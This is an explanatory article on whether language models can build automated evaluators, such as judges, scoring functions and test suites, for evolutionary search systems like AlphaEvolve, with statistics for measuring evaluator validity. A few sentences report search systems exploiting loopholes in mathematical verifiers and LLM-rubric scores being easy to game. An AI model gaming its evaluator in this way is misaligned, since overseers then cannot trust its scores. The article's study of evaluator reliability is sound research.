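# Can language models build automated evaluators where no exact simulator exists?

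## What an automated evaluator does, and what is missing without an exact simulator

An automated evaluator scores a candidate solution to a problem, or marks it pass or fail, without human involvement. For example, a test suite runs a piece of code and compares its output with the right answer. Automated evaluators have become more valuable because large language models (LLMs) can produce candidates far faster than anyone can read them. Developers use the scores as rewards in training and as grades in benchmarks, and automated search programs use them to choose which candidates to keep.

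An evaluator's score matters only as a stand-in for the true quality signal, which is the result people care about, such as a measured experiment, a deployed outcome, or a considered expert verdict. Some domains have an exact simulator, a program whose output equals that signal or differs from it negligibly for the purpose at hand. In the many domains without one, people have to build a proxy evaluator, which takes fewer resources than obtaining the true signal but is less trustworthy. Whether a language model can build one depends first on what the evaluator has to do.

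### The search loop

Two systems from Google DeepMind show the job most clearly: FunSearch, from 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025. Both look for programs that score well on a problem the user has defined, and both work by mutation and selection, with an LLM supplying the mutations. In the account of Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, a run goes like this:

1. The user writes a function called `evaluate`, which maps a solution to one or more numbers (higher is better), and a starting program, which can be crude. Markers in the code show which parts the system may change.
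2. The system draws a parent program from a database, adds a few other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores.
3. An LLM replies with edits to the parent. The system applies them and gets a child program.
4. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
5. The child enters the database with those scores, which affect its chances of becoming a parent later, and the loop returns to step 2.

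Many of the edits in step 3 are bad, but step 4 filters them out, so the LLM can often be wrong as long as the evaluator is right.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, illustrate the idea with the problem of finding a 50-vertex graph that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The evaluator counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden shape. When they used AlphaEvolve on such problems, they mostly had it evolve programs that search for a good object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. Each program is scored by the best object it finds, so a single slow LLM call can lead to millions of fast checks.

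A person could not score candidates fast enough for this loop. FunSearch drew millions of samples from its LLM, and each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples and can take hours to evaluate each one. A mathematician who took five minutes over each of 5,000 candidates would need more than 400 hours, or around ten working weeks. The search would stall in the meantime, because each round of prompts depends on the scores from the previous round.

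The number of iterations per run has been falling. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open-source frameworks similar to AlphaEvolve to ten problems in computer systems research and capped every run at 100 iterations. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) reports runs of 50 iterations at an average cost of $41.37, still with one fixed evaluator for each task. A patient expert could grade 50 candidates, but people rarely stop at one run. Cheng and colleagues tried each framework with two LLMs and repeated everything three times, for a total of up to 18,000 iterations.

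An evaluator used for search also has to guide the search toward better candidates, as well as tell right from wrong. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements in which every cylinder touches all the others. They could have scored an arrangement by the number of touching cylinders, but a continuous score based on the distances between them made the search faster and more successful, because it gives credit when cylinders almost touch.

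### The limit, and what has changed since 2025

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's "main limitation" is that it handles only problems "for which it is possible to devise an automated evaluator". Mathematics and computer science have many such problems. In the natural sciences, they note, researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments, and AlphaEvolve does not cover problems that need manual experimentation. It does let an LLM grade properties that are hard to put in code, but its developers had not optimised it for this use.

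Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that researchers outside Google could not use AlphaEvolve when its white paper came out in May 2025. AlphaEvolve is now a Google Cloud product, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to bring their own evaluation metrics. The old limit remains in *Quantify the optimization target*, an undated page of the product's documentation: "If a person must judge a solution's quality manually, AlphaEvolve cannot search on it."

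The documentation also offers advice on working around the limit. A customer can calculate the score from a formula, time the candidate code on real hardware, replay fixed scenarios in a simulation, or test a trained model on data held back from training. Google recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes, with a quick first check so that only promising candidates get the full one. For goals that depend on taste, it suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which one they prefer, and fitting a logistic regression (a simple statistical model of yes/no choices) to the answers. The fitted model then provides the score. Google warns against using an LLM with a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, as the live score, which it describes as slow, noisy and easy to game. If none of these methods yields a number, the customer's core task becomes building a surrogate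 or simulation that does.

These systems still need an evaluator, and more people now have to build one, which is mostly manual work. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related system, says users must design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand for each task. Estimates of the effort vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, whereas *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and scoring schemes that led it to valid solutions. Both may be right, since a first version may be quick to write but take months to revise.

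### Four kinds of domain

How hard the evaluator is to build depends on what sort of truth a domain has to offer.

Matrix multiplication has an exact check. Each scheme of the kind AlphaEvolve searches for corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, and the number of terms is the number of multiplications the scheme needs. A checker adds up the terms, compares the sum with the fixed array and counts the terms. Anyone can therefore verify AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices, which uses 48 multiplications where the best earlier one needed 49. Some simulators are nearly as reliable as an exact check. Google scored job-scheduling rules for its data centres by replaying historical workloads in a simulator. After deployment, measurements across its machines confirmed the simulated gain, and the new rule recovers on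 average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

In a second group of domains, a faithful simulation or experiment exists, but each run takes a long time. For example, the standard method for designing a photonic cavity, a tiny structure that traps light, computes the electromagnetic field at successive time steps on a three-dimensional grid. Engineers have good reason to trust the result, but one converged run takes about ten hours. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists times like this alongside those for two of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. The last column below is simple arithmetic on the paper's times.

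| Problem | What validation involves | Time for one candidate | 1,000 candidates in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast matrix multiplication | Rebuild the target array exactly and count the terms | about 0.7 milliseconds | under a second |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (how many equal spheres can touch a central one) | Check the separation of every pair among 593 points | about 0.62 seconds | about 10 minutes |
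| Photonic cavity | One 3D field simulation on 16 processor cores | about 10 hours | about 14 months |
| Network congestion control | Simulate 5 seconds of traffic, packet by packet, among 6,144 machines | 11 to 27 hours | 15 months to 3 years |
| Fast charging of batteries | Charge and discharge a physical cell 100 times | about 4 days | about 11 years |

The table makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Its first two rows give only the time to verify a finished result, but during a search AlphaEvolve may run each evolved program for 1,000 seconds before there is anything to verify. A photonic run takes about 160 core-hours, which is not far above the roughly 100 compute-hours per candidate that Novikov and colleagues consider feasible. Parallel hardware can evaluate more candidates at once, but it cannot shorten the sequence of generations, because each must wait for the previous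 one. Fifty generations would take three weeks of photonic simulation or 200 days of battery testing. Even a four-day battery test gives only an early indication of how long the cell will last, since running it to failure takes longer.

The obvious alternative is a simulation that needs less compute. Cheng and colleagues ran a congestion-control search of 100 iterations in about an hour for no more than $15, while the deployment-scale simulation in the table needs at least 11 hours for one design. But a smaller simulation may lose fidelity, which is how closely a simulator reproduces the real system in the respects that matter for the task. For example, a controller that wins on a small network may not win on a large one. Cheng and colleagues are enthusiastic about automated search, but they concede that simulators that are faithful and need little compute are far from trivial to build for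 complex systems such as databases, and that "generated solutions are only as strong as their evaluators".

Some qualities can be judged only by people who know the field. One example is the simplicity of a discovered program, which Novikov and colleagues mention. Engineers care about simplicity because they have to maintain the code. Length is easier to count, but a short program can be unreadable. Two experienced engineers may well agree on which of two programs is simpler and still be unable to write down the rule they used.

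In the last group, the outcome arrives too late to guide the search or can't be observed at all. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a few seconds but which would take years to test for benefits in a general population. When a government chooses one policy over another, nobody can observe what the rejected one would have done in the same place and year. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) names complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as fields that often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators, and these fields cover a large share of what people would like automated search to help with.

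### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for optimism is that checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. From this he derives a "verifier's law" that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is highly verifiable if there is an agreed standard of what counts as good and a check that takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and gives graded scores. The photonic cavity meets most of these conditions, but checking it is far too slow. Program simplicity lacks an agreed standard, and checking the diet is too slow and probably too noisy.

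Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that systems have gone on to solve them. This record provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to check because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. He also gives cases where the asymmetry vanishes or reverses: checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

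More usefully, he argues that people can improve the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written a good set of tests, every later submission takes moments to check. If an LLM could do that advance work, one large effort at the start would make thousands of later checks quick, and domains that now lack an evaluator might get one.

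The doubt is about that advance work. A network can go abruptly from low packet loss to heavy congestion once traffic exceeds what its links and buffers can handle. Suppose an LLM writes a scoring function for network controllers in which loss wrongly rises only gradually with traffic. The function will then give high scores to controllers that run the network at the limit of its capacity. If the same LLM also proposes the controllers, they may well rest on the same mistake, and in that case a high score would show only that the controllers and the scoring function share it. Running the code more often or more carefully would not expose the error.

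This difficulty doesn't show up in Sudoku, because the rules of the puzzle already are the checker. The goal "make this battery last longer" contains no electrochemistry, so whoever writes an evaluator for it has to supply that knowledge, and may need to understand batteries about as well as the person designing the charging schedule. The evaluator must also correctly score the unusual candidates that a search turns up, not just the ordinary ones its author had in mind. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes even in mathematical verifiers.

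Both arguments can be true, since one is about using a check and the other is about making one. The real disagreement is over how much of a domain an LLM already gets right and how many real measurements (single observations of the true quality signal, usually slow or costly) it takes to find the parts it gets wrong.

Researchers have used LLMs in several ways to supply the missing evaluator. An LLM can write checks, such as tests or formal specifications, that a candidate must pass. It can write a scoring function that estimates quality, and Liu and colleagues have LLMs write many of these and keep the ones that best match real results. It can act as a judge that reads the candidate and grades it. It can predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. It can also simulate, either by writing the simulator as a program, known as a code world model, or by playing the part of the environment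 or a person in text. When the LLM writes code, an expert can at least read it and look for errors. A judge or predictor provides no such code to inspect, and a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong grade, so the main way to check either one is to compare its scores with real measurements.

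## How to measure whether an evaluator tracks true quality

Meta-evaluation compares an evaluator's scores with real measurements. The same evaluator can look excellent on one statistic and poor on another, so the right statistic depends on what the evaluator is for.

### Pass or fail

Raw agreement is the share of candidates on which the evaluator's verdict matches the true one. It is easy to report, but it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. The false pass rate is the fraction of bad candidates the evaluator accepts, and the false fail rate is the fraction of good candidates it rejects.

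Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, 1% of them good, and a checker passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Raw agreement is 95%. But 95 good candidates pass along with 495 bad ones, so only about 16% of what passes is good. In general, if $g$ is the share of candidates that are good, $f_p$ the false pass rate and $f_f$ the false fail rate,

$$\text{share of passes that are good} = \frac{g(1-f_f)}{g(1-f_f)+(1-g)f_p}.$$

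When good candidates are rare, reducing false passes helps far more than reducing false fails. Eliminating the checker's false fails would raise the share of passing candidates that are good from 16% to 17%, while cutting its false pass rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 66%.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote checks for machine-written product descriptions, about half of which were good. The selected checks passed 27% of the bad descriptions and failed 39% of the good ones. These rates imply that about 70% of the descriptions that passed were good. If only 1% of the candidates were good and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of those that passed would be good.

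Low error rates are also hard to confirm. If a checker rejects all 100 bad candidates in a test, its false pass rate could be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If only 1% of candidates are good, that rate would make three quarters of its passes bad. Measuring a random sample of the passes gives a direct estimate of the share that are good. False fails are harder to find by sampling. The checker in the example rejects 9,410 candidates, of which 5 are good, so measuring 100 of them would most likely find no good ones.

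Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for matches that would occur by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its overall pass rate but assigned its verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The checker above has $p_o = 0.95$ and $p_e = 0.93$, so its kappa is only 0.26. A checker that rejected everything would reach 99% raw agreement with a kappa of 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports real cases in which LLM judges gave nearly everything the same label, such as "safe". Their verdicts overlapped heavily, but the chance-corrected coefficients were near zero or negative.

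Kappa also depends on the proportion of candidates that are good. If half were good and the error rates stayed the same, the checker's kappa would be 0.90. A kappa from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to a search in which good candidates are rare.

For grades on a scale, a weighted version of kappa penalises each disagreement according to its size. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), LLM judges matched the combined labels of five experts on 92% of yes-or-no validity checks but on only 66.7% of five-level scores. The kappas were still similar, at 0.82 for the validity checks and 0.84 for the scores, because the second kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so near misses lower it only slightly.

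### Rankings

A lab that can afford a few experiments needs to know which candidates to try first. Spearman correlation measures whether the evaluator puts the whole set in the right order. For $n$ candidates without ties,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s true rank and its rank under the evaluator. The result runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Swapping the two worst candidates costs as much as swapping the two best, which is a problem for a lab that will act only on the top of the list.

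Imagine ten charging schedules for a battery and a lab that can test three of them. The lifetimes and rankings here are invented.

| Schedule | True lifetime (cycles) | Rank under evaluator X | Rank under evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 980 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 950 | 3 | 10 |
| E | 900 | 5 | 9 |
| F | 820 | 6 | 8 |
| G | 760 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 640 | 8 | 6 |
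| I | 500 | 9 | 5 |
| J | 300 | 10 | 4 |

Evaluator X ranks the schedules correctly except that it puts A, the best one, fourth. Its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.93, but the lab tests only B, C and D, so it never finds A. Evaluator Y ranks the top three correctly but reverses the order of the rest. Its correlation is only 0.32, yet the lab would find A on the first test.

Top-k regret measures this loss. If $q_i$ is the true quality of candidate $i$ and $T_k$ is the evaluator's top $k$,

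$$\text{regret}_k = \max_i q_i - \max_{i \in T_k} q_i.$$

With $k = 3$, X has a regret of 400 cycles and Y has none. Computing regret requires the true quality of every candidate, including those the evaluator ranked low, so it is mostly practical for benchmark sets that someone has measured in full.

If the user cares about all of the top $k$ and their order, the usual measure is NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It adds up the true quality of the evaluator's top $k$, giving less weight to lower places, and divides by the same sum for the ideal order:

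$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{q_{(j)}}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k},$$

where $q_{(j)}$ is the true quality of the candidate in place $j$. X gets an NDCG@3 of 0.83 and Y gets 1. The measure is sensitive to where the quality scale starts: if every schedule lasted 10,000 cycles longer, X would score 0.98 while still losing the lab the same 400 cycles.

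However, X would be much more useful than Y in an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, because Y would favour the worst schedules as parents until the search produced one as good as C.

### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

A battery test gives each candidate one true value, apart from measurement noise, but experts often score the same work differently. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, describes a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. Only 42% of marks fell within a point of the answer's mean mark.

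A judge's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which studies whether language models abandon their positions under attack, reports kappas of 0.405 to 0.469 between its LLM judge and human annotators. These are low, but slightly above the 0.395 between two humans labelling the same items, although that figure comes from only 30 items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a judge with a higher kappa, 0.753, that still fell well short of the 0.920 humans reached on the same dataset.

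A judge can exceed the level of agreement between human experts, which researchers often call a ceiling. Suppose each expert's score is the true value plus independent noise, and two experts' scores correlate at $r$. A judge that knew the true values would correlate with a single expert at $\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.71 when $r = 0.5$. Its correlation with the average of nine such experts would be 0.95, because averaging removes most of the noise. Adding raters therefore makes the test more accurate, provided they don't share a bias.

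A test set restricted to items on which all annotators agree would make a judge look better than it will be in use. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators agreed unanimously on only about a quarter of the items, and the LLM judge did better the more the annotators agreed.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with the human figure alongside, someone has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test of whether an LLM may replace a human annotator:

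1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 items, and the LLM labels the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person, $j$, and compares the LLM's label and $j$'s label on each item with the labels of the remaining people.
3. Let $L_j$ be the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close to the others as $j$ is, and $H_j$ the share on which $j$ is at least as close as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
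4. A paired t-test checks whether $L_j > H_j - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The winning rate $\omega$ is the share of people for whom the test succeeds, and the LLM passes if $\omega \geq 0.5$.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. This is generous. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an LLM that ties or beats an expert on 70% of items can pass even if the expert ties or beats the LLM on 85%. An LLM that passes is close enough to the expert to be worth the saving, but it may still be worse.

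Higher accuracy does not guarantee a better result on this test. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the majority label on only 38% of items when sorting word associations into 16 categories, but it passed because people also disagreed about how to label them. It failed when comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, even though it matched the majority on 68% of items. The conversation dataset had only three annotators with about 80 items each, so the failure may be partly due to low statistical power.

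Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when closeness is measured by matching labels, the best possible judge always gives the majority answer, so the test rewards imitating the consensus. If the experts are wrong about which batteries will last, a judge that has learned their mistake will pass, and one that predicts the real lifetimes may fail. The test suits domains where a considered expert verdict is the true measure of quality. Where an experiment could settle the matter, the expert verdict is a proxy, and passing the test shows only that the judge agrees with it.

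The test needs the same people to label all the items, which crowdsourced datasets seldom offer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each (three in the standard illustration), replaces one of them with the LLM's label and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. By default, an LLM passes if AltRA-Test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, the LLMs passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations tested. Using the best of several prompts for each LLM raises the figure to 47.3%, though trying more prompts also gives an LLM more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for a decision.

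### Repeatability and shared errors

A judge can give the same score every time (repeatability) without its scores following true quality (validity). People may still accept repeatability as evidence of validity because measuring it takes no human labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older judge models each scored 300 responses three times. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and the other did so for 92.3%, yet their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain these low correlations, because the raters correlated with each other at 0.967 on average.

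A judge may also give the same response different scores on different runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges sampled with some randomness rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but doesn't correct an error that every run repeats.

Suppose that, in the base-rate example, a second checker with the same error rates examines the 590 candidates that passed the first. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, the share of good candidates rises from 16% to 78%. If it is the first checker run again, it will mostly pass the same bad candidates. Yang and colleagues found that when one model votes repeatedly, its errors have correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in one family of models and about 0.7 in another. By the standard formula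 for $K$ votes with equal pairwise correlation $r$, $K/(1+(K-1)r)$, five votes with $r = 0.95$ carry as much information as about 1.04 independent ones. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

Agreement among models can still help to decide which items people should label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the items and chooses the one on which the judge's agreement with other LLMs is closest to its agreement with them over the whole collection. People then label only that subset. The resulting estimates of the judge's correlation with humans had 18.7% less error on average than estimates from a random subset of the same size. The method assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people, which may fail on items that all the models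 get wrong.

### When the target moves

All of these tests treat the human labels as fixed, but the labels can change as people grade. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build checks for a program that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered those criteria by grading. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of failure, and several reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this change in criteria "criteria drift".

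Drift in a grader's criteria undermines an agreement score. If a grader relaxes a rule after 40 items and leaves the early grades alone, a judge that applies the final rule perfectly will disagree with those early grades. One participant knowingly marked acceptable outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades. Regrading the early items after a rule changes repairs the labels but takes more expert time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions. Their participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes, which is too short to tell whether the changes would have tapered off.

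People can also use the same wording to mean different things. Two participants wanted a check that the program extracted no hashtags. One meant that "#Nike" should yield nothing, and the other that it should yield "Nike" without the symbol. The same code satisfied the second participant but not the first.

Even when the criteria are settled, an item may have more than one defensible rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment but has to choose one. If such raters lean towards "not toxic" and the judge leans towards "toxic", their labels will differ even though both read the comment the same way. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every option they find reasonable and comparing the judge with these response sets. They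 prove that single choices are not enough to reconstruct the sets unless the form had an option such as "maybe" for raters who found both answers reasonable. In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs. Judges selected by their agreement with raters' single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, which include every answer a rater would accept. But response sets guessed from single choices can also mislead. The early version includes a case study on toxic comments whose raters had made single choices. Those ratings didn't show how many people who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers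 had to assume a share. When they assumed that none would, the judge picked by agreement with the majority label made the same allow-or-block decision as people on 61% of comments, and the judge picked by response sets did so on only 6%. When they assumed 40% would, the figures were 42% and 96%.

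## Tests, checkers and specifications written by models

Some of the best-measured cases of language models writing evaluators come from programming, because researchers can often compare the verdict from model-written tests with the true verdict on a program. Much of the evidence comes from competition programming. Sites such as Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode run each submission against tests that they mostly keep private, and researchers treat the site's verdict as the true one.

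### From a problem statement to a verdict

A test pairs an input with an expected output. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used GPT-4o to build tests for 26,600 competition problems, a collection they call HardTests. Their pipeline works like this:

1. The model reads the problem statement and a correct solution that a person wrote.
2. It writes ten small inputs directly, and it writes programs that generate larger ones.
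3. It writes a validator, a function that throws out inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a number outside the permitted range.
4. Up to eight human-written solutions run on the remaining inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected outputs.
5. About a quarter of the problems accept more than one answer or format. For these, the model also writes a checking function that decides whether an output is acceptable.
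6. A new candidate program runs on all the tests. It passes only if it gets every one right within the time limit.

The pipeline costs about $0.23 per problem and produces 39 tests on average. It failed on about 18% of the problems that He and colleagues tried, most often because all the supposedly correct human solutions were wrong.

Other pipelines also try out the tests before using them. *CodeContests-O* (2026) runs them on solutions already known to be right or wrong, so it needs a stock of labelled solutions for each problem. It reports false passes and false fails to the model, which then revises its input generator. *CodeHacker* (2026), which builds inputs to break wrong solutions, also had to refine the validators and checkers because weak checkers were giving false verdicts.

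Tests can give a program partial credit. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the share of tests a program passes feeds into a penalty score, so the search can repair a partly working program step by step. But if some expected outputs are wrong, a program that reproduces those mistakes will score higher than a correct one.

### When the expected output is wrong

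Step 4 of the pipeline requires an existing reference solution. Without one, the model has to work out each expected output by solving the problem itself for that input. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) compares the expected outputs in model-written tests with those of a known correct solution. The model's expected outputs were right in 75.6% of 1,039 tests on one problem collection and 70.8% of 541 tests on another.

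These errors compound when a suite combines many tests. If each expected output had a 75.6% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a correct program would pass all ten tests in a ten-test suite only 6% of the time. Whoever builds the suite has to find and remove the bad tests, or stop requiring candidates to pass every test.

Showing the model the program under test can lead it to write worse tests if the program has a bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which model-written tests tended to record what a program did, including its mistakes, rather than what its author intended. Tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

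Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave models only a plain-language requirement, with no source code or worked examples. The resulting tests matched the requirement more closely than they matched the software's actual behaviour. That is desirable when the software may be wrong, but the model may still have misunderstood the requirement. Human review is a weak safeguard here, given the finding stated in the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

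One remedy is to check a property that any right answer must have. For example, one Codeforces problem is to find any two different whole numbers in a given range such that one divides the other. The checking function GPT-4o wrote tests those conditions, so it needs no expected output.

Properties can also help when there is only one right answer, though they usually don't catch every wrong program. In another problem, the task is to find the most expensive meal that combines a main dish and a side dish, given a list of banned pairs. Banning one more pair can never raise the answer, so any program whose answer goes up must be wrong. But a program that always prints zero would also satisfy this property.

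Builders can also compare independently written solutions and trust the outputs on which the solutions agree. This works less well when models write all the solutions, because their mistakes are correlated. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that errors in model-written programs cluster much more tightly than human errors, and that models' solutions easily passed tests written by the same models.

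When there is no reference solution, He and colleagues ask the model for a deliberately slow one. A program that tries every possibility is often much easier to get right than an efficient one. In one example, two players' rows of cards contain wildcards, and the program has to decide whether the rows can be made to match. The model couldn't solve this efficiently, but it could write a program that tries every way of filling in the wildcards. That program is too slow beyond about ten cards, but it can supply the correct expected outputs for smaller inputs. The pipeline then adds one input of the maximum size, which needs no expected output because a candidate passes by finishing in time.

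This method needs a definition of the right answer that a program can search exhaustively. A model can list every way to fill in a few wildcards, but it can't determine how long a battery lasts by enumeration.

### Inputs built to break wrong solutions

A test suite can pass incorrect programs if its inputs are too easy, even when its expected outputs are correct. He et al. have the model describe some flawed programs, work out where they would fail, and then write input generators for those situations.

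Of the four types of input in HardTests, only the type aimed at flawed programs caught a naive solution to one AtCoder problem. The problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. The naive program tries every starting square and walks until it has to stop. On random heights, each walk ends almost at once, so the program is fast and passes. On a steadily falling row, nearly every walk runs to the end, so the number of steps grows with the square of the row's length and the program runs out of time.

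Coverage, a common measure of test quality, would not have revealed the problem. It is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, and even an easy input can execute all of them. The HardTests paper compared its pipeline on 163 programs with SymPrompt, which asks a model for tests that maximise coverage. SymPrompt's tests covered 82% of lines, but only 62% of the programs that passed them were correct. HardTests reached 93% coverage, and 96% of the programs that passed were correct.

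Adding more random inputs soon stops helping. If a single test exposes a given wrong program with average probability $\bar p$, and the tests' successes have an effective correlation $\bar\rho$, Ma and colleagues derive an approximate limit on the probability that any number of tests will expose it:

$$1-(1-\bar p)^{1/\bar\rho}.$$

For example, with $\bar p = 0.2$ and $\bar\rho = 0.1$, even an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to about ten independent ones and catches about 89% of wrong programs. In their experiments, the share of wrong programs caught did level off in this way. The same arithmetic limits repeated votes by one LLM judge.

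Ma and colleagues' method, SAGA, is therefore designed to produce more varied tests. For each problem, a model reads ten correct human solutions, along with pairs of a user's wrong submission and the correct one that followed it. The model then writes scripts that generate inputs meant to distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones. A reference solution provides the expected outputs.

### How often model-written tests give the wrong verdict

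The table below gives error rates from two sets of experiments. He et al. used 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 sample solutions each, to test methods that need no human solution. Ma et al. tested suites of 50 tests on 270 recent problems, with an average of 41 wrong human submissions per problem. Ma et al. measured how many wrong programs each suite caught, so their rows have no false fail rate.

| Source of the expected outputs | False pass rate | False fail rate | Measured by |
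|---|---|---|---|
| The model; tests that a second model's solution fails are dropped | 32.5% | 2.6% | He and colleagues |
| A slow exhaustive solution written by the model | 17.7% | 2.2% | He and colleagues |
| The model, writing complete tests directly | 31.7% | – | Ma and colleagues |
| A reference solution, run on random inputs | 18.9% | – | Ma and colleagues |
| A reference solution, run on SAGA's inputs | 9.4% | – | Ma and colleagues |

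The two groups used different problems and candidates, so only rows from the same group are directly comparable. In both groups, better methods roughly halved the false passes.

At these rates, about 85% of the programs that passed the slow-solution tests would be correct if half of all candidates were correct, but only about 5% would be if 1% of candidates were correct.

SAGA's suites missed 9.4% of wrong submissions overall, and they caught every known wrong submission for only 32.58% of problems. If each problem had 41 wrong submissions and the misses were spread at random, that second figure would be below 2%, so the misses must be concentrated in particular problems. A search could keep finding wrong programs that pass on one of those problems, but might never find one on a problem with a good suite.

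The share of passing programs that are correct also depends on which model wrote them. With human reference solutions and the full set of inputs, 93% of the GPT-4o programs that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model. On the hardest problems, the figures were 82% and 56%. Part of the gap arises because a weaker model writes fewer correct programs to begin with. According to He and colleagues, weaker programmers also more often write programs that give the right answer too slowly, which small tests can't detect.

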